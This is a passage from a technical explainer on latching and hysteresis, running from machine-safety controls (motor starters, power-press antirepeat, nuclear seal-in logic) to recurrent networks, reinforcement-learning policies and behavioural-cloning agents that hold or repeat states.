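| Ready | off | Start rises from 0 to 1 with the guard closed | Running |
| Ready | off | Guard opens, emergency stop or watchdog acts | Tripped |
| Running | on | Someone presses stop | Ready |
| Running | on | Guard opens, emergency stop or watchdog acts | Tripped |
| Tripped | off | Reset falls from 1 to 0 with the guard closed and no fault present | Ready |

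Suppose the start button jams in the pressed position, and a worker then opens the guard to clear some scrap and closes it again.

| Moment | Guard | Start | Reset | State | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start pressed, and jams | closed | 0 → 1 | 0 | Running | on |
| Guard opened | open | 1 | 0 | Tripped | off |
| Guard closed | closed | 1 | 0 | Tripped | off |
| Reset pressed | closed | 1 | 0 → 1 | Tripped | off |
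| Reset released | closed | 1 | 1 → 0 | Ready | off |
| Start button freed | closed | 1 → 0 | 0 | Ready | off |
| Start pressed again | closed | 0 → 1 | 0 | Running | on |

The plain motor equation does much worse, even with the guard inside the latch. If the start button is jammed, the motor starts as the guard closes, while the worker's hand is still on the guard. A jammed start button defeats a reset-dominant stop button in the same way.

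A manual reset would also need the edge requirement on the start signal. If Ready responded to the signal's level instead, releasing the reset button would start the motor.

Edge detection on the start button protects against a steady fault but not against a loose contact, which flickers and produces new edges. Those edges do nothing in Tripped, but in Ready the first one starts the motor. Programs commonly set their remembered "previous" values to 0 at power-up, so a jammed start button looks like a rising edge on the first pass. A program that begins in Tripped ignores that edge. A jammed reset button would cause the same false rising edge, which is another reason to trigger the reset on the falling edge.

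### One stroke per press

On a hand-fed power press, a worker places a piece of metal between the dies, presses a button with each hand, and the slide comes down once. If the control still registers the buttons as pressed when the slide returns to the top, the slide may come down again while the worker is reaching in.

The safeguard is called antirepeat. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Machinery and Machine Guarding* defines it as the part of the control that limits the press to one stroke even if someone holds the controls down. The operator must release all the controls before another stroke can begin. If a stroke is interrupted, every operator must release both buttons before it can resume. Two-hand controls from before 31 August 1971 are exempt from that last rule unless workers put their hands between the dies and rely on devices such as two-hand controls or light curtains for protection.

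The rules allow continuous stroking only if the operator first takes a step in addition to turning the selector to "Continuous" and operating the start controls. A light curtain may stop the slide when a hand enters the beam, but it may start a stroke when the hand leaves only under a separate set of conditions. Otherwise, an empty space between the dies permits a stroke, but the press still needs a command to start one.

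Antirepeat prevents the second stroke but can't stop the first. Some presses have a full-revolution clutch, which cannot disengage until the stroke is complete, as Oregon OSHA explains. On these machines, the motion itself latches for one revolution, and pressing stop halfway down achieves nothing. The federal rule deals with this by keeping the worker far enough away:

distance = 63 inches per second × time

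The 63 is an assumed hand speed. For a press whose clutch can release partway through the stroke, the time is how long the slide takes to stop. If that is 0.2 seconds, the buttons must be more than 12.6 inches (32 cm) from the dies. For a full-revolution clutch, the time is

(1/2 + 1/N) × time for one revolution

where N is the number of points at which the clutch can engage. The worker may press just after one of these points has passed and have to wait for the next, and the dies then take half a revolution to close. At one revolution a second with a single engaging point, the time is 1.5 seconds and the distance is 94.5 inches, or 2.4 metres. Four engaging points would halve it. A part-revolution clutch is plainly better for hand feeding, since a motion that can stop when someone lets go needs much less room around it.

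These requirements apply only to mechanical presses. Section 1910.217 excludes hydraulic and pneumatic presses, press brakes and forging hammers, among others.

### Controls that someone has to hold

A hold-to-run control moves a machine only while a person keeps pressing it, so the command ends if the person falls or walks away. Electrically, it is a motor starter without the seal-in contact. Two-hand press controls can work this way. When several operators share a press, the slide must stop if any of them takes a hand off a button. For "inch" mode, which moves the slide in small steps during setup, the rule requires either both hands on the controls or a single control out of reach of the dies.

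A control that stops a machine when released protects people who let go, but someone who is frightened or receiving an electric shock may clench instead. The handheld panels that technicians use to program industrial robots therefore have a three-position enabling switch. Holding the switch in the middle position permits movement, which the technician commands with a separate control. Releasing the switch or squeezing it all the way stops the robot. As the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch passes back through the middle, but movement stays blocked until the technician has released it completely.

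People can still tape down a hold-to-run button, and some will if holding it down makes a long job unbearable. The 2023 edition of ISO's machine-control standard has a clause on reducing the motivation to defeat safety functions. Reducing that motivation seems the right place to begin, because a determined worker will usually find a way around a switch.

### Welded contacts

All the safeguards so far end a command, but that doesn't stop the motor if the contactor's main contacts have welded together. Designers put two contactors in series, so that either can stop the motor, and check both after every stop. Each contactor has an auxiliary contact that is mechanically linked to the main contacts and cannot close while any of them is welded. If either auxiliary contact fails to close after a stop, the control prevents a restart.

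The state machine needs this check on the transition from Ready to Running as well as on the reset, because an ordinary stop goes to Ready without passing through Tripped.

The press rule applies the same principle to the whole control system on presses where workers put their hands between the dies. A fault must leave the normal stopping action intact and prevent the next stroke until someone corrects it. A brake monitor checks stopping performance on every stroke and prevents the next one if the brake is too worn. If the stopping time rises from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, the required distance between the buttons and the dies grows from 12.6 to 15.75 inches, so buttons mounted 14 inches away are now too close.

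This kind of check works only when the machine stops. On a machine that runs for months without a break, one contactor can weld unnoticed. If the second welds before the next stop, the motor will keep running when it should stop. Such machines need deliberate stops for testing.

### Protective actions that must finish

Nuclear plants appear to follow the opposite rule. Their protection systems shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling when measurements cross set limits. Under IEEE 603, the standard that US rules apply to these systems, a protective action must run to completion once it starts, and returning the system to normal must require a deliberate act by an operator.

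The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) directs reviewers to check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features that carry the action through to completion. These work on the same principle as the motor starter. The seal-in may include a time delay, and it does not have to take effect until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, provided the response is still fast enough. This can prevent a brief burst of noise on a sensor wire from triggering a full emergency response.

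Protective commands are sealed in because a successful protective action often removes its own trigger. For example, if low pressure started the emergency pumps and their command followed the sensor, the pumps would stop once they restored the pressure, then start again when it fell. A sensor might also fail in the heat and steam of the accident after giving the correct signal.

US rules currently refer to the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 with a 1995 correction sheet, though some older plants may follow the standard's predecessor. The NRC's review guidance is now in its sixth revision, from 2016. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes adopting the 2018 edition, with comments due by February 2026.

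Engineers have argued over how broadly the rule applies. Heil (1986), in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action*, recounts that during voting on the 1980 edition, some asked whether requiring deliberate operator action meant that a system could not end its own operation automatically. The committee changed the text to clarify the point. For example, switching off a pump when the tank it fills is full is ordinary control, and the pump can come back on if the level drops. But a sensible rule keeps a person in charge of deciding that the emergency is over and standing the system down.

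That person can still be wrong. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators misread the situation and reduced their flow.

### What may latch and what should lapse

Machine and nuclear rules both let an output latch if it holds the safe state, which is not always "off". A press is safe when its slide is still, so a stop may latch. A hot reactor is safe only while cooling continues, so the pump latches on. In both cases, leaving the safe state takes a separate human decision. For most machines, a trip may latch, but a demand for motion or energy should last no longer than the person's reason for making it.

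This is because a motion command that lasts too long can cause someone to lose a hand, while an overlong trip usually just interrupts production. The press rule applies the same principle to padlocks by requiring each press to have a main power switch that can be locked only in the off position.

Permissives need different reset rules from trips. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification, whereas interlocks that block a dangerous action are self-resetting by nature. If the machine is in Ready, closing a guard can therefore restore the permissive automatically, because nothing moves until someone gives a fresh start command. If opening the guard caused a trip, closing it is not enough to reset the trip.

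Sometimes two protective actions conflict. An emergency pump has trips that shut it down to prevent damage, but during a nuclear accident, keeping it running may matter more than protecting it. In an arrangement the NRC describes, plants block the non-essential trips on such equipment and sound an alarm in the control room instead. Licensing guidance allows this only if an operator would have enough time to respond.

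### The case for automatic restart

Requiring a manual reset can cause harm when nobody is nearby to perform it. If a brief dip in voltage stops a drainage pump at an unattended site, an engineer may need two hours to get there and press a button, and by then the site may have flooded. In a mine or a chemical process, losing ventilation or cooling for that long could be more dangerous than an unexpected start.

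Availability is also a reasonable argument for automatic restart where stops are frequent and harmless. *Operational Safety*, a chapter in a mobile robot manual, describes robots that stop when their safety lasers detect an obstacle they can't avoid. If the obstacle moves away, the robot resumes by itself, but after an emergency stop a person has to act before it can resume. A warehouse robot that needed a button press every time someone crossed its path would be nearly useless, and staff would soon look for ways to disable its lasers.

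Automatic restart is acceptable only if the machine can check for whatever would make restarting dangerous. The robot's lasers scan the space it is about to enter, but a gate switch detects only whether the gate is closed, which is not good evidence that the cell behind it is empty.

Whether a stop requires a manual reset also depends on its cause. MiR's robots require someone to press Restart after an overspeed stop, even if nobody has pressed an emergency button. An obstacle in a robot's path is little evidence of a fault, but a robot that has exceeded its speed limit may have one, and restarting could trigger it again.

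Limiting the number of automatic restarts is often a good compromise for remote equipment. Overhead power lines use automatic reclosers, switches that cut the supply when they detect a fault and restore it a moment later, because many faults come from lightning or a passing branch and clear by themselves. After a few failed attempts, the recloser stays open until a person resets it. Crews turn off automatic reclosing before working on the line, since even one retry could kill them.

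## Recurrent networks that hold a state after the input ends

A recurrent neural network can acquire a latch during training without anyone intending it. The network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step from the new input and the state's previous value. This feedback can hold the state in place after the input ends, much as the auxiliary contact in a motor starter keeps the motor running after the start button is released.

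Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used the term "information latching" for keeping definite bits of information in a system's state variables over the long term. They wanted networks to do this because the right answer at the end of a long sequence often depends on something near the start. A network had to store information for any length of time, despite noise in the input, and learn to do so in a reasonable time. They showed that these requirements conflict over long sequences, because the training signal that could teach a network which bit to store gets weaker as the storage becomes more reliable.

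Information latching concerns the state, so it produces a latched output only if the output follows that state.

### One unit with two resting states

Their test system was a single neuron with a feedback connection:

x_next = tanh(w·x + u)

Here x is the state, u the input and w the feedback weight. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If w = 2 and there is no input, a resting state must satisfy x = tanh(2x), which is true at 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575.

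Near a resting state, each step multiplies a small displacement by 2(1 − x²). At 0 the multiplier is 2, so the displacement doubles and the state moves away. At ±0.9575 the multiplier is 0.166, so the displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size and the state returns. The unit can therefore store one bit, the sign of x, but only if w is greater than 1.

Now suppose the state is at −0.96 and the input slowly rises. The lower resting state moves towards zero and becomes less stable, and it disappears when its multiplier reaches 1. That happens where 2(1 − x²) = 1, or x = −0.7071. Putting this value into x = tanh(2x + u) gives the threshold:

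u = artanh(−0.7071) + 2 × 0.7071 = −0.8814 + 1.4142 = 0.5328

The only resting state is positive above this input and, by symmetry, negative below −0.5328. Between the two thresholds the unit keeps the sign it had, like the thermostat between its two temperatures.

An input of 0.5 moves the state from −0.96 to −0.80, and the state goes back when the input ends, however long it lasted. An input of 0.6 has a different effect:

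| Steps with u = 0.6 | State x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 |
| 1 | −0.866 |
| 3 | −0.771 |
| 6 | −0.667 |
| 9 | −0.496 |
| 11 | −0.146 |
| 12 | +0.299 |
| 13 | +0.833 |
| 14 | +0.979 |

If the input ends after 11 steps, the state returns to −0.96, but if it ends after 12, the state continues to +0.96 and stays there with no input. The flip takes this long because an input of 0.6 is only just above the threshold, so the state moves slowly past the point where the lower resting state used to be. An input of 1 flips the unit in three steps.

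Releasing the latch takes as much input as setting it. Once the unit is at +0.96, an input of −0.6 must last at least 12 steps to release it, and a shorter one has no lasting effect.

Larger networks have boundaries of the same kind. A resting state that draws in nearby states is an attractor, and the set of states it draws in is its basin. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) describes how a state that crosses into another basin moves toward a different attractor, which can turn a small difference into a large one. In the single unit, one extra step of input determines whether the state settles at −0.96 or +0.96.

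### Why a reliable latch is hard to train

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. After each answer, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. To assign credit to an early event, the calculation has to pass back through every step in between. The argument of Bengio and colleagues runs as follows:

1. To hold a bit against noise, the state has to stay where the update shrinks small differences. Elsewhere noise can grow until it pushes the state into another basin.
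2. Where differences shrink, each step multiplies a small change in the state by a factor below 1.
3. The effect of an early change on a later state is the product of all these factors, so it falls exponentially with time.
4. The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the steps at which the network used that weight. Once the network has latched, early steps add almost nothing and recent ones dominate.
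5. The gradient therefore barely reflects the possibility that a different early state would have led to the right answer.

In a network with many units, the factor is a matrix of derivatives. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, by El Hihi and Bengio, restates the condition for reliable storage using these derivatives. They must be smaller than 1 in size, so their product quickly approaches zero.

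The single unit shows how steep the trade-off is:

| Feedback weight w | Resting states | Thresholds | Multiplier per step | Effect left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | ±0.710 | ±0.078 | 0.619 | 0.008 |
| 2 | ±0.958 | ±0.533 | 0.166 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ±0.995 | ±1.303 | 0.031 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Bengio and colleagues also tried to train this unit by adjusting its feedback weight and first three inputs. The remaining inputs were noise. With sequences of 20 steps, training seldom succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and longer sequences made it extremely difficult. In one series, the weight was fixed at 1.25, the noise variance was 0.2, and training adjusted only the first three inputs. Noise that strong exceeds the 0.078 threshold at most steps, so a unit with that weight could not hold a bit reliably over a long sequence.

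They did not claim that training was impossible. Starting with short sequences helped greatly when the problem had a short version. Simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes, did well on all three of their test problems but needed about ten times as much training as the other methods.

The same difficulty arises when retraining a network that already latches. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes that gradients vanish in networks that store information in stable states, and suggests that learning a new task may require additional measures, such as injecting noise. A network that has learned to hold an output for too long could therefore be slow to correct by further training alone.

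### A release that training can shape

The best-known answer to vanishing gradients is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In the form now in general use, it keeps its content in a cell c:

c_next = f·c + i·g

Here g is the proposed new content, i is the input gate and f is the forget gate. Both gates have values between 0 and 1. At every step, the network uses trained weights to calculate them from the current input and its own previous output. The cell keeps its content when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and replaces it with g when f is near 0 and i is near 1.

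The equation resembles the one for the motor starter. The forget gate f corresponds to NOT Stop, and the new content corresponds to Start. But an engineer decides which button stops the motor, while training determines which inputs lower f in an LSTM. The network can therefore learn to release the state it holds, but it will do so reliably only for events like those where clearing the cell helped during training.

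Gradients also shrink less, because each step along the cell multiplies a small change by f. With f at 0.99, 37 per cent of the change remains after 100 steps. The drawback is that the cell has no resting state to pull it back, so any noise that passes the input gate stays in the cell. The cell's content also fades by the same 1 per cent per step, so a cell with a fixed f below 1 isn't a latch. An LSTM can still latch if its own output keeps its gates in the right position. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) argues more generally that keeping information is related to keeping gradients but distinct from it, and that a network's attractors also matter.

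### Adding latches on purpose

Some researchers concluded that ordinary gated networks latch too little. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, started from the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They changed it so that each cell feeds back only to itself, with a strength a that can go up to 2:

h_next = k·h + (1 − k)·tanh(input + a·h)

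Here h is the cell's state and k sets how slowly it changes. The cell has two stable states when a is above 1, like the single unit above, and only one, at zero, when a is 1 or less. The network recalculates a at each step, so it can turn a cell into a latch and release it.

In a test of the bistable cells, each network received a random number, then a long run of others, and had to output the first one at the end. Always answering zero gives a mean squared error of about 1. On sequences of 600 steps, the LSTM's error was 0.999 and the GRU's was 0.993, so they had learned nothing useful. The bistable cells had an error of 0.158, and a variant in which cells also influence each other's feedback strength had an error of 0.0005. On sequences of five steps, the LSTM and GRU were slightly more accurate than both types of bistable cell.

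Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming Up Recurrent Neural Networks to Maximise Reachable Multistability Greatly Improves Learning*, found a way to add latching to any recurrent network. Most standard networks begin training with a single stable state, and on long-memory tasks their error fell only as they gained more stable states. The researchers therefore added a warm-up stage before training, which adjusts the weights so that different example sequences leave the network in different stable states. The warm-up greatly improved learning on long-memory tasks but sometimes made the answers less precise.

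The single unit's behavior may explain the loss of precision. It pulls states of −0.80 and −0.99 to the same −0.96, so it keeps the sign but loses the value. Lambrechts and colleagues recovered much of the precision by warming up only part of the network.

The task of recalling the first number in a sequence rewards a network for holding a state but never requires the network to clear it, whereas a controller usually has to do both.

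### Policies that have to replace an old cue

In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which old information becomes wrong. In Endless T-Maze, an agent sees a left or right cue at the start of a corridor, walks to the junction and has to turn the way the cue indicated. With one corridor, the agent only has to remember the cue. Each further corridor begins with a new cue, so the agent has to overwrite the old one in its memory.

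They trained all the agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. One agent used an LSTM. Another used GTrXL, a transformer that consults stored records of its past. Two had structured memories: Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), whose traces fade by a set rule, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), which learns what to strengthen or suppress. The last had no memory. These are the shares of trials in which the agent turned correctly in every corridor, for corridors of length 10 and for corridors of random length up to 10:

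| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

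Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did best because its forgetting is learned and responds to the situation. The contrast with FFM, whose memory fades at a set rate, fits this explanation. Such a memory resembles a time-delay relay, which works well when the right delay is always the same. If corridors vary in length, a good delay for one is wrong for the next, but a forget gate can respond to the new cue whenever it appears.

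They also compared the LSTM with a GRU and with a plain recurrent network without gates. The plain network succeeded in only a few of the settings. The GRU did much better, though it generalized less well than the LSTM to corridor lengths it had not trained on. This is decent evidence that gates help, but weaker evidence for the forget gate in particular, because an LSTM and a GRU also differ in other ways.

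The scores also don't show that the failing agents were stuck on old cues. GTrXL did no better than a coin toss with a single corridor, so its failure with several is weak evidence about overwriting. If the cues are independent, an agent that always followed the first one would get through three corridors a quarter of the time, well above the scores of FFM and SHM at random lengths. Random lengths seem to add another difficulty, since they also halved the score of the agent without memory in a single corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite.

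The paper gives each score as a mean and standard error over ten runs, but some of the printed errors are as large as 0.31, and the standard error of ten scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed about 0.17. Either the averages cover fewer runs or the printed errors are standard deviations. In either case, the gap between the LSTM and the others at random lengths is large enough to remain credible, but the smaller differences may not be.

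Their other task, Color-Cubes, requires selective updating. The agent must fetch cubes of named colours on a small grid while other cubes jump to new places, so it has to change one remembered position and keep the rest. Every agent scored zero on both harder versions. Even in the easiest version, with one cube and nothing to overwrite, the LSTM succeeded only 52 per cent of the time, while FFM, SHM and GTrXL always succeeded. The zero scores do not show which part of the task causes the agents to fail.

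#### ALER

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, combine an LSTM with a separate memory of ten slots. At each step, the network spreads a total write weight of 1 across the slots, and each slot changes by

new content = (1 − weight) × old content + weight × proposed content

A slot that receives a weight of 0.99 keeps only 1 per cent of its old content, while the other slots barely change. The agent can therefore replace one item in a single step and leave the rest alone, as Color-Cubes requires.

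ALER succeeded in at least 82 per cent of trials in all sixteen versions of Endless T-Maze. The new cue could be read correctly from the slot memory 52 per cent of the time before a write, about as often as by guessing, and 99 per cent of the time afterwards, which indicates that the write stores the cue.

They also added tasks in which a later sign changes the meaning of a stored cue, for example by reversing left and right. The agent needs the old cue to work out the new direction, so it must not erase it. ALER scored at least 99 per cent on all five versions of the simplest of these mazes, but the abstract gives no result for Color-Cubes. The same team also designed both the agent and the mazes, so a test on someone else's task would be more convincing.

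### Policies that settle into a loop

A trained policy can also hold a repeating pattern instead of a fixed state. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on small mazes and simple video games, using several kinds of network and two very different training methods. Each policy tried the same maze many times in a row. After each attempt, the program moved the agent back to the start without resetting its hidden state, so the policy could use what it had found earlier.

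After a few attempts, each policy settled on a route, and its hidden state then followed the same closed loop on every attempt. When either the agent's surroundings or its hidden state was disturbed, the loop changed briefly and then recovered. A closed loop that draws in nearby paths is called a limit cycle.

The researchers measured the attraction by running each policy twice from almost identical starting points and averaging the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changed at each step. A value of −0.1 would mean the gap shrinks by about 10 per cent per step. The values clustered below zero for trained policies and were positive for untrained networks, where the gap grew.

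Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the repeated restarts. Each restart brings nearly the same observations, and a network that shrinks differences settles into the rhythm of a regularly repeating input. But the rhythm continues only if the hidden state produces the actions that lead to those same observations. The loop therefore runs through both the controller and its surroundings, and the output sustains itself in a more complicated way than it does with the badly aimed door sensor.

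The attraction that removes a disturbance could also resist a wanted release, though Li and colleagues did not test this inference. Suppose a route becomes unsafe but stays passable, and the only sign is a small change in what the agent observes. If that change moves the hidden state no further than the disturbances it recovers from, the policy will probably keep taking the route. Training would have done little to prevent this, because the maze never changed within a series of attempts, so leaving a successful loop earned no reward.

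A large change, such as a wall across the route, would be much more likely to break the loop. Li and colleagues also found that similar behaviours have neighbouring loops, which they think makes adaptation easier. Their results cover only tasks with repeated attempts. A policy that runs without restarts may settle into a fixed state or something else.

### How to measure hysteresis in a trained network

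The most direct test is to raise an input slowly, lower it again without resetting the hidden state, and plot the output against the input in both directions. In the single unit with w = 2, the output jumps up when the input rises just above +0.53 and jumps down when it falls just below −0.53. The gap between these thresholds shows how far the input has to reverse before the output switches back, which is more useful to a designer than knowing only that the network has memory.

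The tester should repeat the ramp at slower speeds, because only true hysteresis leaves a gap however slowly the input moves.

In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) applied this method to a simulated agent that regulates its own uncertainty. The target rose from 0.15 to 0.45 and fell back over 30,000 steps, with no reset at the turn. Over 30 pairs of runs, the controller used clearly different amounts of corrective effort at the same target, depending on whether the target was rising or falling. The protocol uses only one ramp speed, so a slow response may account for part of the difference. The agent is a mathematical model and not a trained policy, but the procedure and Ziegler's summary measure, the area between the two curves, carry over to trained networks.

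A ramp can miss stable states that its particular input never reaches. Lambrechts and colleagues instead start from many different histories. They take hidden states from a batch of example sequences, run the network from each one under the same constant input until it settles, and count the distinct end states. The score is that count divided by the number of histories. If four histories lead to two end states, the score is 2/4, while a network with no latch reaches only one end state and scores 1/4. As with a time-delay relay, the tester has to wait long enough for the network to settle.

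This count assumes that the network comes to rest, so it doesn't work for a policy in a limit cycle. For such a policy, a tester can record a sequence of observations and replay it to copies that start with different hidden states. Because the recording doesn't respond to the policy's actions, any difference that persists between the copies must come from the hidden state, not the surroundings.

### What zeroing the hidden state does

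The usual reset for a recurrent network sets its hidden state to zero. ALER resets both its LSTM and its slots this way at the start of every episode. If the hidden state alone was holding an output, the reset ends the latch immediately, regardless of the thresholds or how long a release signal would have had to last.

Zero is not always the "off" state. In the single unit, it is the unstable resting state between the two stable ones. If someone resets the unit to zero and the next input is as small as 0.01, the state climbs to +0.95 within ten steps, even with no further input. To release this unit safely, the reset has to set it to −0.96. Zero is a safer reset value for a network that always began training episodes there, because the network has learned to act from that state, but someone still has to check what it does after a reset to zero in the middle of a task.

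A reset also erases information the policy still needs. An agent that loses its cue halfway down a T-maze corridor can only guess at the junction. Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in their mazes. When they randomised all but the few dimensions of the hidden state most closely tied to behaviour, policies typically settled on the best route in about 50 steps. When they randomised only those few, the policies went back to exploring and typically needed about 250 steps. A reset would zero the state instead of randomising it, but the policy has to find the route again in either case.

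The benefit may not last, either, because the observations that drove the network into a loop can do so again if they are still arriving. Zeroing the hidden state also leaves everything outside it in place. A policy that receives its own previous action as an input can go on repeating that action. A language-model agent carries its history as text, which compaction summarizes but doesn't erase.

Resetting the state at the start of each episode loses little useful information, because most of the old information is out of date by then. But it doesn't help when the goal changes partway through an episode. In that case, something other than the network has to decide when to reset, because a network that has failed to detect the change can't be relied on to trigger a reset. A policy also has no equivalent of the press control's Ready state, in which nothing moves until someone presses start.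 It produces an action on the next step after a reset, so if the reset follows a dangerous action, a separate interlock has to block the output until a person or another system allows it to resume.

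## Learned controllers that repeat their previous action

A policy with no hidden state can still latch through its surroundings, like the automatic door with the badly aimed sensor, if it has learned to repeat its last action in response to that action's visible effects. This kind of latch can't be released by resetting a hidden state.

Most of the known cases come from behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning. An expert, either a person or another program, performs a task many times, and a recorder stores each observation with the action the expert took. Training then adjusts a network until it predicts the expert's actions from the observations. The network is scored only on these predictions and doesn't control anything until training has finished.

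### More history, worse driving

One camera image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving or whether a pedestrian has just walked behind a van, but a few earlier images would. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual belief that a longer history helps because it fills these gaps. The only objection was that a longer history might require a larger network, which could overfit by memorising its training examples.

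But several research groups had found that policies drove best when given only the latest image. Overfitting couldn't explain this, because policies given more history predicted the expert's actions better, even on recordings not used in training.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints one such result, from a policy that drove in the video game GTA V. When the policy was also given the car's recent path, it predicted unseen expert actions better but drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

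This failure is called causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from that light. But when the network is driving, it will brake only if the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes.

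To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in several control tasks. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. The policy's score fell from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown, and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro. In Pong, the policy with the number on its screen again predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it.

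#### The car that would not move off

Even a single moment's input can contain information about a policy's last action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA driving simulator. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and stored nothing between steps. Some cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again.

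The researchers call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car with a speed of zero nearly always stays at zero for the next step, so the policy learns to associate low speed with no throttle. Once the car stops, the policy applies no throttle, which keeps the car stopped. If someone pushed the car, the policy might well drive on, because the loop runs through the car's speed and not through a latch inside the controller.

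Codevilla and colleagues counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of these failures grew with the amount of data. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add examples of stationary cars staying stationary. Most of the best overall results came from policies trained on 10 hours.

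They partly fixed this by adding a second output that predicted the car's speed from the image during training. This pushes the network to find visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a traffic light. In dense traffic, the success rate rose from 28 to 42 per cent in the training town and from 13 to 24 per cent in a new town with new weather, though some cars still got stuck.

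### A hundred steps at a red light

Suppose an expert is already braking at a red light when a 100-step recording starts. The expert brakes for the first 60 steps, then the light turns green and the expert applies the throttle for the remaining 40.

A policy that always copies the previous action predicts 99 of the 100 steps correctly, missing only step 61, when the expert switches to throttle. It is right again at step 62 because the previous action in the recording is now the expert's throttle. When the policy drives a real car, no expert supplies that correction. The policy copies its own braking at step 61 and at every step after that, so it never gets the car moving.

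Now compare it with a policy that responds to the traffic light but misreads three of the images:

| Policy | Errors in 100 steps | Accuracy | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the previous action | 1 | 99% | Never moves off |
| Responds to the light | 3 | 97% | Moves off, with occasional mistakes |

Training that rewards accuracy will select for the first policy, which repeats the previous action. In the motor starter notation, this policy is M_next = M, a seal-in circuit with no start or stop button.

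The network can infer the previous action from two successive images, even without receiving it as a separate input. If the scene has not shifted between the images, the car was standing still and the expert was probably braking. Wen and colleagues called the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem, and the inertia problem is a special case of it.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when this happens. Training favours copying if the fraction of steps at which the expert's action changes unpredictably is smaller than the training error of the policy that would perform best in practice. In the example, these values are 0.01 and 0.03, so the condition holds. It predicts more copying when the expert acts smoothly and when the images are hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the argument is not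 fully rigorous, since some other policy might both predict and drive better.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

A policy can have a low success rate without copying its previous action, so Wen and colleagues (2020) measured how predictable each policy's actions were. They trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone, and tested it on six simulated robots. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert on all six. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone.

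One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement when it should have bent. Some copies of another robot, HalfCheetah, never started to move. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. A robot that is stuck for any reason produces predictable actions, which weakens this correlation as evidence.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) designed a more direct test in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. They took moments when a car was moving and the policy correctly chose to keep driving, then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one. The road ahead was unchanged, but the history now looked like that of a stationary car. An ordinary policy with access to past images switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of these cases.

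This is close to the latching test because it keeps the present scene fixed and changes only the evidence of past actions. An engineer could also run it on recordings before putting a policy in a car.

### Finding the true causes by trial

De Haan and colleagues tried to identify which inputs the expert had used. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. Because n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, they estimated how much each input contributed from a limited number of runs instead of trying every subset.

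This raised the Pong score from −4.0 to 11.6 and the UpNDown score from 24.8 to 66.3, but the Enduro score only from 30.5 to 32.4. The games took 1,000 trial episodes, while two simpler tasks needed only tens. Each trial runs a policy that may be bad, which is harmless in Pong but not on a public road. The method also needs a short list of separate inputs, so the researchers first compressed each game image to 30 numbers.

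### Removing the previous action

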